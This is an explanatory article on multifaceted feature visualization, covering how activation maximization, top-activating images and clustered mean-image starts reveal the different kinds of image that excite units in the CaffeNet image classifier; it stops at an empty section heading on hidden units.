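# Multifaceted feature visualization and the early evidence that one unit in an image classifier can respond to several concepts

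## Units in an image classifier and the images that excite them

Multifaceted feature visualization is a technique for studying what individual units in an image classifier respond to. An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and outputs a label, such as "bell pepper" or "school bus". Its units, also called neurons, are simple computing elements arranged in layers, and their settings come from training on labelled photographs. No programmer decides what a unit in the middle of the network is for, so researchers have to find out afterwards, usually by looking for images that make the unit respond strongly. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) introduced the technique in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* because existing methods tended to produce one kind of picture per unit, which left out much of what the unit responded to. They also found units that responded to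 things with no obvious connection to each other, and they could not tell what those units represented.

The approach predates these networks. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images on a screen while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found one that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Neuroscientists call such images the cell's preferred stimuli. In their survey of the methods, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) present the search for a unit's preferred images as the same experiment on an artificial network. The artificial version has a large advantage because the experimenter can read every connection in the network and calculate how any change to the image would alter the response.

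### CaffeNet, layer by layer

The 2016 experiments used CaffeNet, a network that comes with Caffe. In *Caffe* (2014), Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues released this open-source software for training and running convolutional networks. BAIR, the Berkeley research group behind the software, describes CaffeNet as AlexNet "with a minor variation". Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, and a variant of it won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin.

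ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. The contest used 1,000 of its classes, with about 1.3 million images for training and another 50,000 (the validation set) for checking the result. The usual measure of error is the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. Nguyen and colleagues report an error of 20.1% for their CaffeNet and 18.2% for AlexNet, and they regard the differences between the two networks as inconsequential.

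An image enters CaffeNet as a grid of 227 by 227 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. The first layer, conv1, has 96 filters, each a small block of weights 11 pixels wide, 11 pixels high and three colours deep. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the filter's *activation* at that position. The network then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation until the filter has covered the whole image. The activations from one filter form a grid called a *channel*. Because the filter's weights are the same at every position, the channel maps where one particular pattern occurs in the image. The next layer applies its own filters to the stack of channels, much as conv1 applies its filters to the three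 colours.

Here, a *unit* in a convolutional layer means a whole channel rather than one of its many activations. The fifth layer, conv5, has 256 units, each with a 13 by 13 grid of activations.

A single activation depends on only part of the image, called its *receptive field*. In conv1, the receptive field is the 11-pixel-wide patch under the filter. It widens from layer to layer because each later filter combines several neighbouring positions in the layer below. Pooling steps between some of the layers widen it further by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, which leaves a coarser grid. The widths in the table are calculated from the filter and pooling sizes that Krizhevsky and his co-authors give for AlexNet.

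| Layer | Units | Width of the receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 11 pixels |
| conv2 | 256 | 51 pixels |
| conv3 | 384 | 99 pixels |
| conv4 | 384 | 131 pixels |
| conv5 | 256 | 163 pixels |
| fc6 | 4,096 | whole image |
| fc7 | 4,096 | whole image |
| fc8 | 1,000 | whole image |

The last three layers are fully connected ("fc"). Each unit in these layers takes a weighted sum of all the activations in the previous layer. The units are not tied to positions in the image, so each has exactly one activation per image.

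The 1,000 units of fc8 are *class units*, one for each ImageNet label. A final step, the softmax, turns their activations into probabilities, and training adjusts all the weights in the network so that the correct label gets a high probability. The label therefore determines in advance what a class unit should respond to. The "bell pepper" unit should respond to bell peppers, and a strong response to lizards is an error. Every unit before fc8 is a *hidden unit*. Hidden units have no assigned labels, and training shapes them only through their effect on the network's final output.

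Hidden units can still respond to recognizable concepts, even ones for which the training dataset has no class. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, built a tool that displays every activation while a person moves in front of a webcam. They found that unit 151 of conv5 responded to human, cat and lion faces across changes in size, pose and lighting, although ImageNet has no "face" class. They argue that the network learned to detect faces because faces are useful partial evidence for some of the labels ImageNet does have.

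An image's *layer code* is the list of all the activations in a layer. For fc6, the code has 4,096 numbers. For a convolutional layer, Nguyen and colleagues use the activations of all the channels at a single position, which gives 384 numbers in conv3. Codes are useful for comparing images. Krizhevsky and his co-authors took test images and found the training images whose codes in the last hidden layer were closest to theirs. Two photographs can have similar codes even if they differ in nearly every pixel, so the distance between codes measures how similarly the network represents two images.

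### Collecting the images that excite a unit most

The simplest way to learn what a unit responds to is to run a large set of images through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and look at the images that activate it most, called its *top-activating images*. For a convolutional unit, it is often useful to look only at the patch of each image that falls within the receptive field around the position where the activation peaked, since nothing outside that patch could have influenced that activation. Zeiler and Fergus popularized displaying the top nine in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013).

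The images are real and therefore easy to interpret, but they can be ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that if a picture of a bird on a branch excites a unit, the picture alone does not show whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Zeiler and Fergus partly addressed this with deconvolution, a procedure that highlights the parts of an image behind a given activation. The dataset may also lack the most informative images. If every photograph of a certain fish also shows water, ranking the images cannot reveal whether the unit responds to the fish or the water.

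### Synthesizing an image by gradient ascent

The alternative, *activation maximization*, needs no dataset. Erhan, Bengio and two co-authors introduced it in 2009. It starts from some image, often random noise, and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the chosen unit's activation. The final picture is the unit's *synthesized image*, also known as its preferred image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) were, by their own account in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, the first to apply the method to classifiers trained on ImageNet.

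Written as a formula, the goal is to find

x* = argmax [ a(x) − R(x) ]

Here x is an image, a(x) is the chosen unit's activation when the network processes x, and R(x) is the *regularizer*, a penalty that grows as x becomes less like a natural image. "Argmax" means the x that maximizes the bracketed expression.

It is possible to search for x* step by step because a network is, as *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill, puts it, generally differentiable with respect to its input. An image for CaffeNet consists of 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 numbers. One step of the search begins by running the current image through the network to get a(x). Backpropagation, the same calculation that training uses, then works backwards through the layers and produces a derivative for each of the 154,587 numbers, which states how much the activation would change if that number went up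 slightly. In training, the optimizer uses such derivatives to alter the weights while the images stay as they are. Here the weights stay as they are and the image changes:

new x = x + ε × (∂a/∂x − ∂R/∂x)

The step size ε is a small number that the experimenter picks by trial and error. Nguyen and colleagues use separate step sizes for the activation and the penalty, but one is enough to show the idea.

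Suppose one pixel has a value of 50, measured from the dataset's average (the numbers here are invented). The derivative of the activation with respect to that value is 0.6, so raising the value would raise the activation. Simonyan and his co-authors used a penalty of λ times the sum of all squared pixel values. With λ = 0.003, the penalty's derivative at this pixel is 2 × 0.003 × 50 = 0.3. Subtracting this from 0.6 leaves 0.3, so a step size of 10 raises the value by 3, to 53. If the activation's derivative stayed at 0.6, the value would keep rising and level off at 100, where the two derivatives cancel. In practice that derivative changes because each step also alters all the other pixels, and the experimenter repeats the whole calculation until the activation passes a threshold or a set number of steps is reached.

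For class units, Simonyan and colleagues maximized the activation before the softmax, because the probability after the softmax can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. But an image that strongly excites one class unit may also excite others. According to the 2019 survey, an image made to excite the "hartebeest" unit is likely to excite the "impala" unit strongly as well, since the two animals look alike.

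Without the regularizer, the search usually ends in an unrecognizable picture. The survey's example for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit is fine-grained static with no visible pepper, yet the network labels it "bell pepper". Natural-looking images are such a small part of all possible images that the search can raise the activation without coming near them. It is less clear why the result should be fine static in particular, but Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. The conv1 filters for fine detail have far lower average activations than the filters for coarse edges (5.4 against 90 in one comparison), so the next layer may need larger weights to use them, and larger weights would amplify fine detail when the derivatives are propagated back to the pixels.

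Several regularizers were in common use by 2016. The squared penalty in the example discourages extreme pixel values. Gaussian blur does not fit neatly into the formula as a penalty, so researchers blur the image slightly after every step or every few steps, which removes static but also dulls real edges. Total variation penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, which smooths out static while keeping edges sharp. Jitter uses a canvas somewhat larger than the network's input and optimizes a randomly placed window of it at each step, so patterns have to excite the unit in more than one position. It gives crisp pictures, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it fixed neither the unnatural colours nor the tendency to repeat fragments of an object across the image.

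A synthesized image therefore depends partly on the regularizer as well as on the unit. Yosinski and his co-authors tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four. For the "gorilla" unit, the four gave visibly different pictures, some dense with detail and others little more than sparse outlines. They recommend looking at all four together, which is sensible because one picture alone is weak evidence that a unit ignores whatever the picture leaves out.

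### The assumption of one feature per unit

By about 2015 researchers had both tools and often showed a few synthesized images beside nine real ones, with a short description such as "face detector". Nguyen and colleagues argue that the techniques of the time assumed that each unit detects only one type of feature. Researchers could have made this assumption without believing it, because it was largely built into their procedures. The formula above specifies one best image, and starting from new random points often produced much the same picture. The nine highest-ranked real images can all be of one type even when the next few hundred include others.

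Yosinski and his co-authors described early evidence that one unit can respond to several concepts. A unit in conv5 responded most strongly to dog faces, and its top nine images contained no flowers. With a webcam running, the unit also responded to flowers on a blanket. There were hints of this in the synthesized images, but anyone who looked only at the top nine would have missed it.

The class unit for "grocery store" has to respond both to rows of produce and to a storefront seen from outside. These look nothing alike, but the label covers both. A unit excited by several types of image that share a meaning is *multifaceted*. A unit that responds to several kinds of input with no common meaning is *polysemantic*. Dog faces and flowers, for example, share no meaning that is easy to name. The label helps to decide which description fits a class unit. A hidden unit has no label, so someone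 has to judge from images alone how many kinds of thing excite it and whether they belong together. It is far from obvious that either real or synthesized images can settle that.

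## Why one optimized image hides what a unit responds to

Many different images can strongly activate a single unit in CaffeNet. For the "bell pepper" unit, these include images of red, green and yellow peppers, whole or cut open, alone or in a pile. Activation maximization returns only one image, which may show a single kind of pepper or combine pieces of several kinds. Someone who sees only that image cannot tell which of these happened, or how much of the unit's behaviour it represents.

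Neuroscientists have the same difficulty when they look for the stimuli a neuron prefers. Nguyen and colleagues mention a cell in the human brain that responded both to photographs of the actress Halle Berry in costume and to her name in print. A researcher who had found only one of the photographs would have had little reason to try text.

### What the highest point reveals about a function

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved in *Don't trust your eyes* that the maximum of a function guarantees little about its other values. They treat a unit as a function that takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1. A viewer receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values, which is more than most visualizations provide. The viewer must then predict the activation for a new image.

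A viewer who ignores the pictures and always guesses the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations will never be wrong by more than half the range. Without further knowledge of the function, no way of interpreting the pictures guarantees a smaller error. For any rule the viewer adopts, there is a function with the same two pictures and the same two values for which that rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. This holds for neural networks as well as for arbitrary functions. The viewer cannot even be sure of judging correctly whether a new image's activation is closer to the highest value or the lowest.

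Two units could both reach an activation of 1 for the same picture of a red pepper and 0 for the same plain grey image. One might stay near 0 for everything except red peppers, while the other is also close to 1 for green peppers, lizards and tractors. Activation maximization can return the same picture for both, so the picture doesn't show which unit also responds to other things.

The pictures are enough in narrow cases, when the function is constant or is a straight line in a single input number. If the function can change only slowly from one image to the next, the viewer can at least tell which end of the range a new activation is closer to. Image classifiers do not fit that description well. Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that a slight change to a photograph of a school bus can make a network label it "ostrich".

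This is a worst-case result, and training does not select for units that mislead viewers. A picture full of fur is still some evidence that a unit responds to fur. The theorem shows that a single picture isn't guaranteed to reveal what a unit responds to, but only experiments can show how often such pictures mislead in practice.

### Repeating the search from different starts

An obvious remedy is to run the search from several starting images and compare the results. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) tried this in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, the paper that introduced activation maximization. They used a deep belief network and a stack of denoising autoencoders, which learn from images without labels, rather than image classifiers. The two datasets were 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits, each 28 pixels wide, and 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12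 pixels wide.

For each unit, they started from nine images of random pixels and used the derivatives to raise the unit's activation until it stopped rising by much. After each step, they rescaled the image to the average length of the images in the dataset, so the search couldn't raise the activation just by making every pixel more extreme. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. In the third layer, most of the starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar final activations. This surprised them, because a unit that deep is a complicated function of its input and could easily have had many separate peaks. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or the units tended to have one dominant peak, at least in these networks.

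Two other results in the same paper make that conclusion less general. The deep belief network can also generate images, so the researchers held one second-layer unit on and looked at what the network generated. For the digits, each unit seemed to have one or two types of image, and the average of a unit's images sometimes looked like two digits laid on top of each other. This shows that some units in these small networks were associated with more than one type of image. It does not show that activation maximization missed a type in any particular unit, because the repeated starts displayed in the paper were for a different layer.

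Erhan and colleagues also found that the search no longer settled on a single best image when they enlarged the natural patches from 12 to 20 pixels across. They suggested that the method had worked earlier because the digits and smaller patches were relatively simple data. CaffeNet's images are more than ten times as wide as the larger patches, so the nine-start experiment is weak evidence about CaffeNet in either direction.

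Yosinski and colleagues later showed images from four random starts per unit for selected units in all eight layers of such a network. The images varied more in higher layers, with a large jump between conv5 and fc6, which they took to mean that higher units tolerate larger changes in the image. They picked the examples by hand and judged the variation by eye. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues still write that different random starts often converge to similar results. The two observations are compatible if the four images differ mainly in the position and number of objects. For example, four images of green peppers in different arrangements would vary considerably but would not show that the unit also responds to red peppers.

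### Several appearances in one picture

Simonyan and colleagues made one picture per class, always starting from an all-zero image, which corresponds to the average of the training images. Because the starting image was fixed, there is no random variation to examine. They wrote that each picture captured "different aspects of class appearance" and evidently considered this a strength.

In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues treated the same property as a defect. They cite pictures by Simonyan and colleagues among those that repeat recognizable fragments, such as several ostrich heads with no bodies, without assembling them. They hypothesized that the formula does not specify which type of image to produce, so different areas of the picture may develop towards different types. One area might become the skin of a red pepper while another becomes part of a green one. This would also help explain the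 unnatural colours, since the picture would be a compromise between photographs with quite different palettes.

The search method makes this plausible. A patch of shiny red skin in one corner can raise the "bell pepper" activation even if the opposite corner is turning green. A single step can strengthen an already visible ostrich and start another one elsewhere, because the derivatives do not separate these changes.

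But a unit that responds to only one kind of pepper could also produce an image full of fragments. The 2019 survey gives two possible explanations for this. The network may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin, and not the shape of a whole pepper. Or it may have learned the shape, but a search that changes individual pixels may be bad at putting a whole object together. A composite image therefore suggests, but does not establish, that a unit responds to several types of image.

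More realistic images do not necessarily show more variety. Nguyen and colleagues describe a later method that produces the image with a second network, trained to generate natural-looking images, and optimizes only that network's input. The images improved greatly but closely resembled the nine real images that activated the unit most.

### A toy example with two patterns

Whether a new starting point helps depends on how a unit combines the patterns it responds to. In this example with invented units, u and v are two patterns, such as a dog's face and a flower, each represented by a vector of length 1. The vectors are perpendicular, so a pure example of one pattern has no overlap with the other. The image x is also a vector of length 1, and this constraint replaces the regularizer. The overlap between x and u is the dot product u·x, the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.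 ReLU, which CaffeNet applies to its filters' outputs, replaces negative numbers with zero.

The *additive* unit sums the two overlaps before applying a threshold:

a(x) = ReLU(u·x + v·x − 0.5)

The *either-or* unit applies a separate threshold to each overlap:

a(x) = ReLU(u·x − 0.8) + ReLU(v·x − 0.8)

A pure image of u has an overlap of 1 with u and 0 with v. The additive unit gives 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the either-or unit gives 0.2 + 0 = 0.2. An equal blend of length 1 is (u + v)/√2, which has an overlap of 0.707 with each pattern. The additive unit gives 1.414 − 0.5 = 0.914 for this blend. The either-or unit gives 0 because 0.707 is below both of its thresholds. The table also includes images 20 degrees from one of the pure patterns.

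| Image | Additive unit | Either-or unit |
|---|---|---|
| pure u | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| mostly u (20 degrees towards v) | 0.782 | 0.140 |
| equal blend | 0.914 | 0 |
| mostly v (20 degrees towards u) | 0.782 | 0.140 |
| pure v | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With the additive unit, a search that starts at pure u raises the activation by mixing in v until the blend is equal. A search that starts at pure v ends at the same blend. Repeating the search from other starting points would give the same composite, so an experimenter might conclude that the unit responds to a single object that is half dog and half flower. The blend's advantage in activation grows with the number of patterns. For four perpendicular patterns added in this way, a pure image still gives 0.5, while the equal blend gives 1.5.

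With the either-or unit, mixing some v into pure u lowers the activation, so a search that starts at pure u stays there. A search that starts at pure v likewise stays at v, so finding both patterns takes two searches from suitable starting points.

Random noise is a bad starting point for optimizing an image for this unit. A random image the size of CaffeNet's input typically overlaps with u or v by only about 0.003, far below 0.8, so both terms and their derivatives are zero and the search has no direction to follow. Searches from noise do make progress in real networks, so real units cannot be this abrupt. Still, the example suggests why a search that starts from an image resembling one of the patterns might reach a result that a search from noise would not, which is the idea behind starting from an average of similar photographs.

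New starting points therefore reveal variety only in either-or units. In an additive unit, the search reaches the blend unless something stops it. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) notes that random restarts and varied starting images can yield several pictures, but neither method explicitly optimizes the pictures to differ. An experimenter could instead optimize two images together and penalize them for being similar. In the toy example, this could reasonably produce the "mostly u" and "mostly v" images, since each gives 0.782, not far below the maximum.

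In *Feature Visualization*, the ordinary synthesized image for one unit in the image classifier GoogLeNet suggested the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and edges that curved downwards. When several images were synthesized with a penalty for resembling one another, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. Fur texture was a better description of what the unit responded to, and real images broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The check against real images was important because the penalty can also make images differ by adding details the unit does not need. The newer method in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generates images that vary while a unit's activation stays at roughly the same level, which avoids the focus on peak activation.

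Ordinary photographs would not distinguish the two toy units. Few photographs show a dog's face and a flower at equal strength, and few show both a shop's facade and a close-up of its produce. If a dataset has no blended images, both units respond to the same two groups of photographs, and the experimenter would not see that one responds even more strongly to a blend. Synthesized images can reveal this difference, although the blend may never appear in the network's normal inputs.

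Nguyen and colleagues came close to testing which kind of unit is more typical. They took two photographs of different types from the same class, made a series of weighted averages between them, and started activation maximization for the class unit from each average. For the "ostrich" unit, the results usually showed either large heads against a blue sky or distant birds on a grassy plain, not a mixture of the two. The "fishing reel" unit mostly produced either a fisherman against water or a fish on grass. When the search started from averages of a stuffed pepper and a cut-open one, it produced what looked like whole peppers instead of either type.

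On this evidence, class units are closer to the either-or kind when the types are whole scenes, which is encouraging for methods that vary the starting image. But the evidence covers only a few classes, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that an unguided search mixes fragments of several types. Both may be true if the result depends on the starting image. An average of two photographs gives the search a layout and a colour scheme to follow, while noise provides neither. Hidden units may also differ from class units, since for some of them the search converges on one picture even from very different starting images.

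### How nine real images can miss a type

Real images seem to avoid these problems. Zeiler and Fergus objected in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that a single optimal image doesn't show how far the input can change before the unit stops responding. Earlier researchers had tried to measure how quickly the activation falls off around the optimum, but in higher layers the pattern is too complicated for a local approximation. Such a measurement would also miss a separate peak elsewhere, as in the either-or unit. Zeiler and Fergus intended their grid of nine real images to show how varied the input could be.

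Nine images can still be too few to show everything a unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to two types of image, and 90% of the images that excite it are of the first type (these figures are invented). If the top nine are effectively a random draw from those images, the chance that the rarer type is missing from the grid is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If the common type also tends to produce slightly higher activations, the rarer type could be missing almost every time.

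Yosinski and colleagues found that unit 151 of conv5, a face unit, also responded to cats and lions. Its top nine images were all human faces, so anyone who relied on them would have missed its response to animals. Unit 111 in the same layer also responded strongly to the cat in front of the webcam, but its top nine images were all cats. Comparing the two sets of images would have suggested that the units had nothing in common. The webcam demonstration shows that "human face" was too narrow a description of unit 151, but it cannot establish how often the unit responds to animals or how strong those responses usually are.

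A grid can also exaggerate variety. Zeiler and Fergus describe a unit in their network's fifth layer whose top patches appeared to have little in common. Their deconvolution procedure indicated that the unit was responding to the grass in the background. Someone who grouped those patches by the objects in the foreground would have counted several types instead of one.

Later studies confirm that images further down the ranking often differ from those at the top. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced a method for describing units automatically, includes images sampled from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% for the most interpretable units of two networks. The descriptions matched the top 0.1% well, but many images in the wider samples showed quite different, only slightly related concepts. Units for simple properties such as colour were more consistent.

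These lower-ranked images may differ partly because the dataset contains too few better matches. ImageNet's validation set averages 50 images per class, or 0.1% of the set. Even for a perfect detector of one class, the top 1% would include 450 images of something else. *CLIP-Dissect* gives a similar explanation, that the dataset may not contain many images of each complex concept. An image therefore needs a high activation as well as a high rank to show that the unit responds strongly to images of its type.

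The weaker responses may still matter to the network. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of a unit's causal effect, and that the images behind lower activations are often very different from the top ones and hard to predict from them. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a network with a known bias that was visible in images from the middle of the activation range but not in those with the highest activations. Whether such images count as further types of the same unit's preferred input depends on the threshold. A low threshold includes weak and perhaps accidental responses, while a high one risks leaving out flowers because dog faces score slightly better.

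## How to make a separate image for each group of exciting images

When activation maximization starts from an average of two photographs, it usually ends at one type of image rather than a blend. To get a picture of every type, an experimenter has to find the types first and then keep each search close to one of them. Multifaceted feature visualization keeps the search close by choosing its starting image. A method from the previous year instead changed which of the network's units could influence the search.

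### Switching off parts of the network

That method comes from Wei, Zhou and colleagues' *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (2015). They used AlexNet to study how a classifier represents the different "styles" of a single class, such as the very different photographs labeled "pool table".

For a class unit, the derivatives that guide activation maximization pass backwards through fc7 and fc6 before they reach the pixels. On the way, ReLU acts as a set of switches. A unit with a positive total lets the derivative through unchanged. A unit with a negative total has an output of zero, and a slight change to the image leaves it at zero, so the derivative stops there. For the score s of one class, the calculation is

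∂s/∂x = w · M₇W₇ · M₆W₆ · M₅ · ∂c/∂x

Here w holds the class unit's weights, W₇ and W₆ hold the weights of fc7 and fc6, and c is the output of the convolutional layers. M₇, M₆ and M₅ are the switches, or *masks*, with a one for each active unit and a zero for each inactive one.

The current image normally determines the masks, which switch units on or off, but Wei and colleagues chose some of them in advance. Suppose, as an invented example, that one fc7 unit responds to shiny red skin and another to shiny green skin, and that both raise the "bell pepper" score. If both units are on, the derivatives can push one part of the picture towards red and another towards green. If the second unit is off, only the push towards red remains.

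To find useful masks, they collected the fc7 codes of a class's images and applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates each code as a sum of a few shared patterns, each with a weight of zero or more. They called these patterns topics. A topic is a list of 4,096 numbers, like a code, so its non-zero entries can serve as a mask for fc7. Each mask then produces an image of one style.

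fc7 is a sensible place to look for styles because each class score is a weighted sum of the fc7 activations. If "pool table" has the highest score for two codes, it also has the highest score for any average of the two. All the codes the network would label "pool table" therefore form one connected region, and the topics describe different parts of it.

Other masks gave other kinds of variation. After pooling, the output of conv5 is a 6 by 6 grid of positions, and leaving only some of them on shows what the class unit responds to in that part of the image. The "terrier" unit responded to a dog's head nearly everywhere, while the "monastery" unit responded to domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom. Wei and colleagues also tried random masks for fc6 and fc7, similar to those used in training the network. In the examples they show, changing the mask altered the style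 of the object more than changing the random starting image did. This fits the earlier observation that random restarts often lead to similar pictures, although the comparison rests on very few examples.

The second part of their method corrects the colours. They started from a photograph with its red, green and blue channels shuffled and then optimized the image to match the original's pooled conv5 activations. This gave six pictures with very different colours whose activations differed from the original's by less than 1%. The activations evidently leave an image's overall colouring almost undetermined, so the method adds a *patch prior*, a penalty that grows when small patches of the picture differ from the most similar patches in a database of natural ones. For a picture of a class, the database can come from validation images of that class.

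They measured the effect on a different task, inversion, which means reconstructing a photograph from its activations. The original photograph is known, so the error can be calculated as the length of the difference between the two images divided by the length of the original. Over 100 validation images, the error was 0.51 for an earlier method that started from white noise. It fell to 0.45 when that method started from matched natural patches, and to 0.32 with the patch prior. A better starting image therefore gave only about a third of the total improvement. Class pictures have no original to compare with, so the evidence that they improved is visual.

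Nguyen and colleagues credit Wei and colleagues with the first method of the same kind as theirs, but add that it showed only two facets per class unit and could not systematically show them all. The count of two is roughly right for some of the examples, such as "orange" and "pool table", for which Wei and colleagues display two styles each. They also found three styles for "Angora", though they used these to fill in part of a photograph and not to make free-standing pictures. Their main display of topics covers variation in scale, angle, colour, status and content, which is hard to describe as a pair of facets. The method is not limited to two facets, because the number of topics is a setting of the factorization, much as the number of groups is a setting in the 2016 algorithm.

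### From 1,300 photographs to ten starting images

The algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues takes a set of images and a number k, and produces k pictures for one unit. For a class unit, they used all of the roughly 1,300 training images labeled with that class, and set k to 10. Because they chose the images by label alone, some may excite the unit only weakly, and images from other classes are excluded even if they excite it strongly.

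For "bell pepper", the first step is to run all 1,300 photographs through the network and record the fc7 code of each. Grouping the photographs by raw pixels would mostly sort them by background colour and the pepper's position, while the fc7 codes are less sensitive to exact position. Nguyen and colleagues describe grouping by these codes as using the network's abstract knowledge of images to find the types. The groups therefore reflect differences that affect the network's codes, which may not be the ones a person would pick.

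Principal component analysis (PCA) then shortens each code from 4,096 numbers to 50. PCA finds the direction in which the codes vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. It describes each code by its position along the first 50 of these directions. The usual reasons for this step come from van der Maaten and Hinton, who introduced the next stage of the procedure in *Visualizing Data Using t-SNE* (2008). They reduced their data to 30 dimensions because this made the distances faster to calculate and removed some noise without distorting the distances much. Here, the 1,300 pepper images form about 844,000 pairs, and the distance for each pair is now calculated from 50 numbers per image.

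The third step, t-SNE, places the photographs on a flat map so that images with similar codes end up near each other. For every image i, it first turns the distances to the other images into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σ²ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σ²ᵢ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between images i and j, and the sum runs over every image except i. Suppose, for example, that σ is 1 and there are three other images, at distances of 1, 2 and 5 from image i. Their exponentials are 0.607, 0.135 and about 0.000004, so the nearest image has a probability of 0.82, the next 0.18 and the furthest practically zero.

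The experimenter sets a value called the *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of close neighbours each image should have, and t-SNE finds the σ for each image that gives this number. σ is therefore smaller for images in crowded regions than for images in sparse ones. The perplexity in the example is about 1.6, and typical values for real data lie between 5 and 50.

The t-SNE algorithm calculates a similar set of probabilities from the points' positions on the map, but uses 1/(1 + distance²) instead of the exponential. It starts with a random arrangement and moves the points by gradient descent until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. For "bell pepper", the result is a scatter plot of 1,300 small photographs, so a person can check whether similar peppers are close together.

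The fourth step uses k-means to divide the photographs on the map into ten groups. The algorithm picks ten centres, assigns each photograph to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its photographs, and repeats the last two operations until the assignments stop changing. The groups for "bell pepper" include one of single red peppers on a white background, one of several red peppers together, and one of yellow peppers. Three more contain green peppers, one on the plant, one on a cutting board and one against a dark background. Another group contains stuffed peppers.

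### Averaging fifteen photographs

In the fifth step, the algorithm takes the 15 photographs nearest the centre of a group and averages them pixel by pixel. If all 15 show a red pepper on a white background, the average has white corners and a reddish blur in the middle, because the peppers differ in size and position. Details that vary independently between photographs shrink to about a quarter of their usual strength, because averaging 15 independent values reduces the spread by a factor of √15, or about 3.9.

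Nguyen and colleagues also tried 1, 50, 100 and 200 photographs. They report that 15 worked best but don't show the comparison. A group has 130 photographs on average, so 200 is more than most groups contain. With 15 per group, the ten starting images draw on at most 150 of the 1,300 photographs, or about 12%. The resulting pictures represent the middle of each group, and anything unusual near its edge doesn't influence them.

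The last step is activation maximization for the "bell pepper" unit, starting from the mean image. Only this step uses the unit itself, so the first five would give the same result even if the unit were defective, as long as the fc7 codes stayed the same.

Nothing in the formula keeps the picture close to its starting image, so the search can move away from the group's type of image. For the stuffed peppers, it did not produce a proper picture of stuffing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the unit may ignore the stuffing or give it little weight. If so, the experimenter can learn something from the failure that the photographs alone could not show. They also tried a penalty for moving away from the mean image's fc7 code, but it did not improve the results in preliminary tests.

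It is not entirely clear why a blurry average helps. One proposal is that it provides a colour scheme and a rough layout, which the search then fills in. Another is that it contains faint copies of all 15 photographs, and the search recovers one or a few of them. A related suggestion is that the average is already near the set of natural-looking images, so the search has less far to move.

The results slightly favour the layout explanation. When the search started from an average of 15 photographs, it often departed from the strongest visible outlines and drew the object at another scale. A cheeseburger and a milk can both came out smaller than their mean images suggested. The mean image for "milk can" also had a blurry brown surface, which became a table under the can. If the search were mainly recovering faint copies, it should have followed the outlines more closely. Nguyen and colleagues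 call these observations inconclusive, which seems right because they describe only a few cases.

### Smoothing the picture

The optimization can easily turn the soft mean image into static, so total variation has to be controlled carefully. The total variation of a row of pixels is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours. It is 10 for the row 0, 0, 10, 10, also 10 for 0, 3, 7, 10, and 30 for 0, 10, 0, 10. A penalty on total variation therefore discourages static but is the same for a sharp edge and a gradual one. With squared differences, the penalty would be 100 for the sharp edge and only 34 for the gradual one, so the optimization would blur edges wherever possible.

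Researchers usually include total variation in the regularizer R(x), but Nguyen and colleagues handled it in a separate step. Each iteration first changes the image to raise the unit's activation, then replaces the result with a smoother image that is still close to it. A parameter λ controls how close, with smaller values allowing more smoothing. The smoothing is itself an optimization problem, and each step of activation maximization requires 100 iterations of the split Bregman algorithm to solve it. They found this method more flexible than a penalty and its results slightly better. They also added jitter, although total variation alone looked just as good in their tests.

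*Center-biased regularization*, a separate technique from the same paper, is meant to reduce repeated fragments. Heavy smoothing tends to produce a single blurry object in the middle of the picture, so the procedure starts with such a blur and then sharpens it in a way that gives new fragments little chance to appear.

The optimization has five phases. The first three last 150 iterations each, and λ rises from 0.001 to 0.08 and then to 2, which weakens the smoothing. The step size falls from 11 to 6 to 1, and the canvas grows from 227 to 272 to 327 pixels across. The network's input is always a window 227 pixels across. Jitter would normally place this window anywhere on the canvas, but this method keeps it near the centre until the last phase. The fourth phase spends 30 iterations on the central region alone, and the fifth lets the window move anywhere for 10 more so that the edges do not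 look much blurrier than the middle.

Center-biased regularization reduced the number of duplicates but did not always leave a single object. It also could not add a setting: a milk can generated from an ordinary start had no particular surroundings, and the table appeared only when the search began from a mean image. Nguyen and colleagues saw no substantial improvement when they added center-biased regularization to the multifaceted method. The mean image may already provide the same bias, because ImageNet photographs usually have one object near the middle.

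### What changes for a hidden unit

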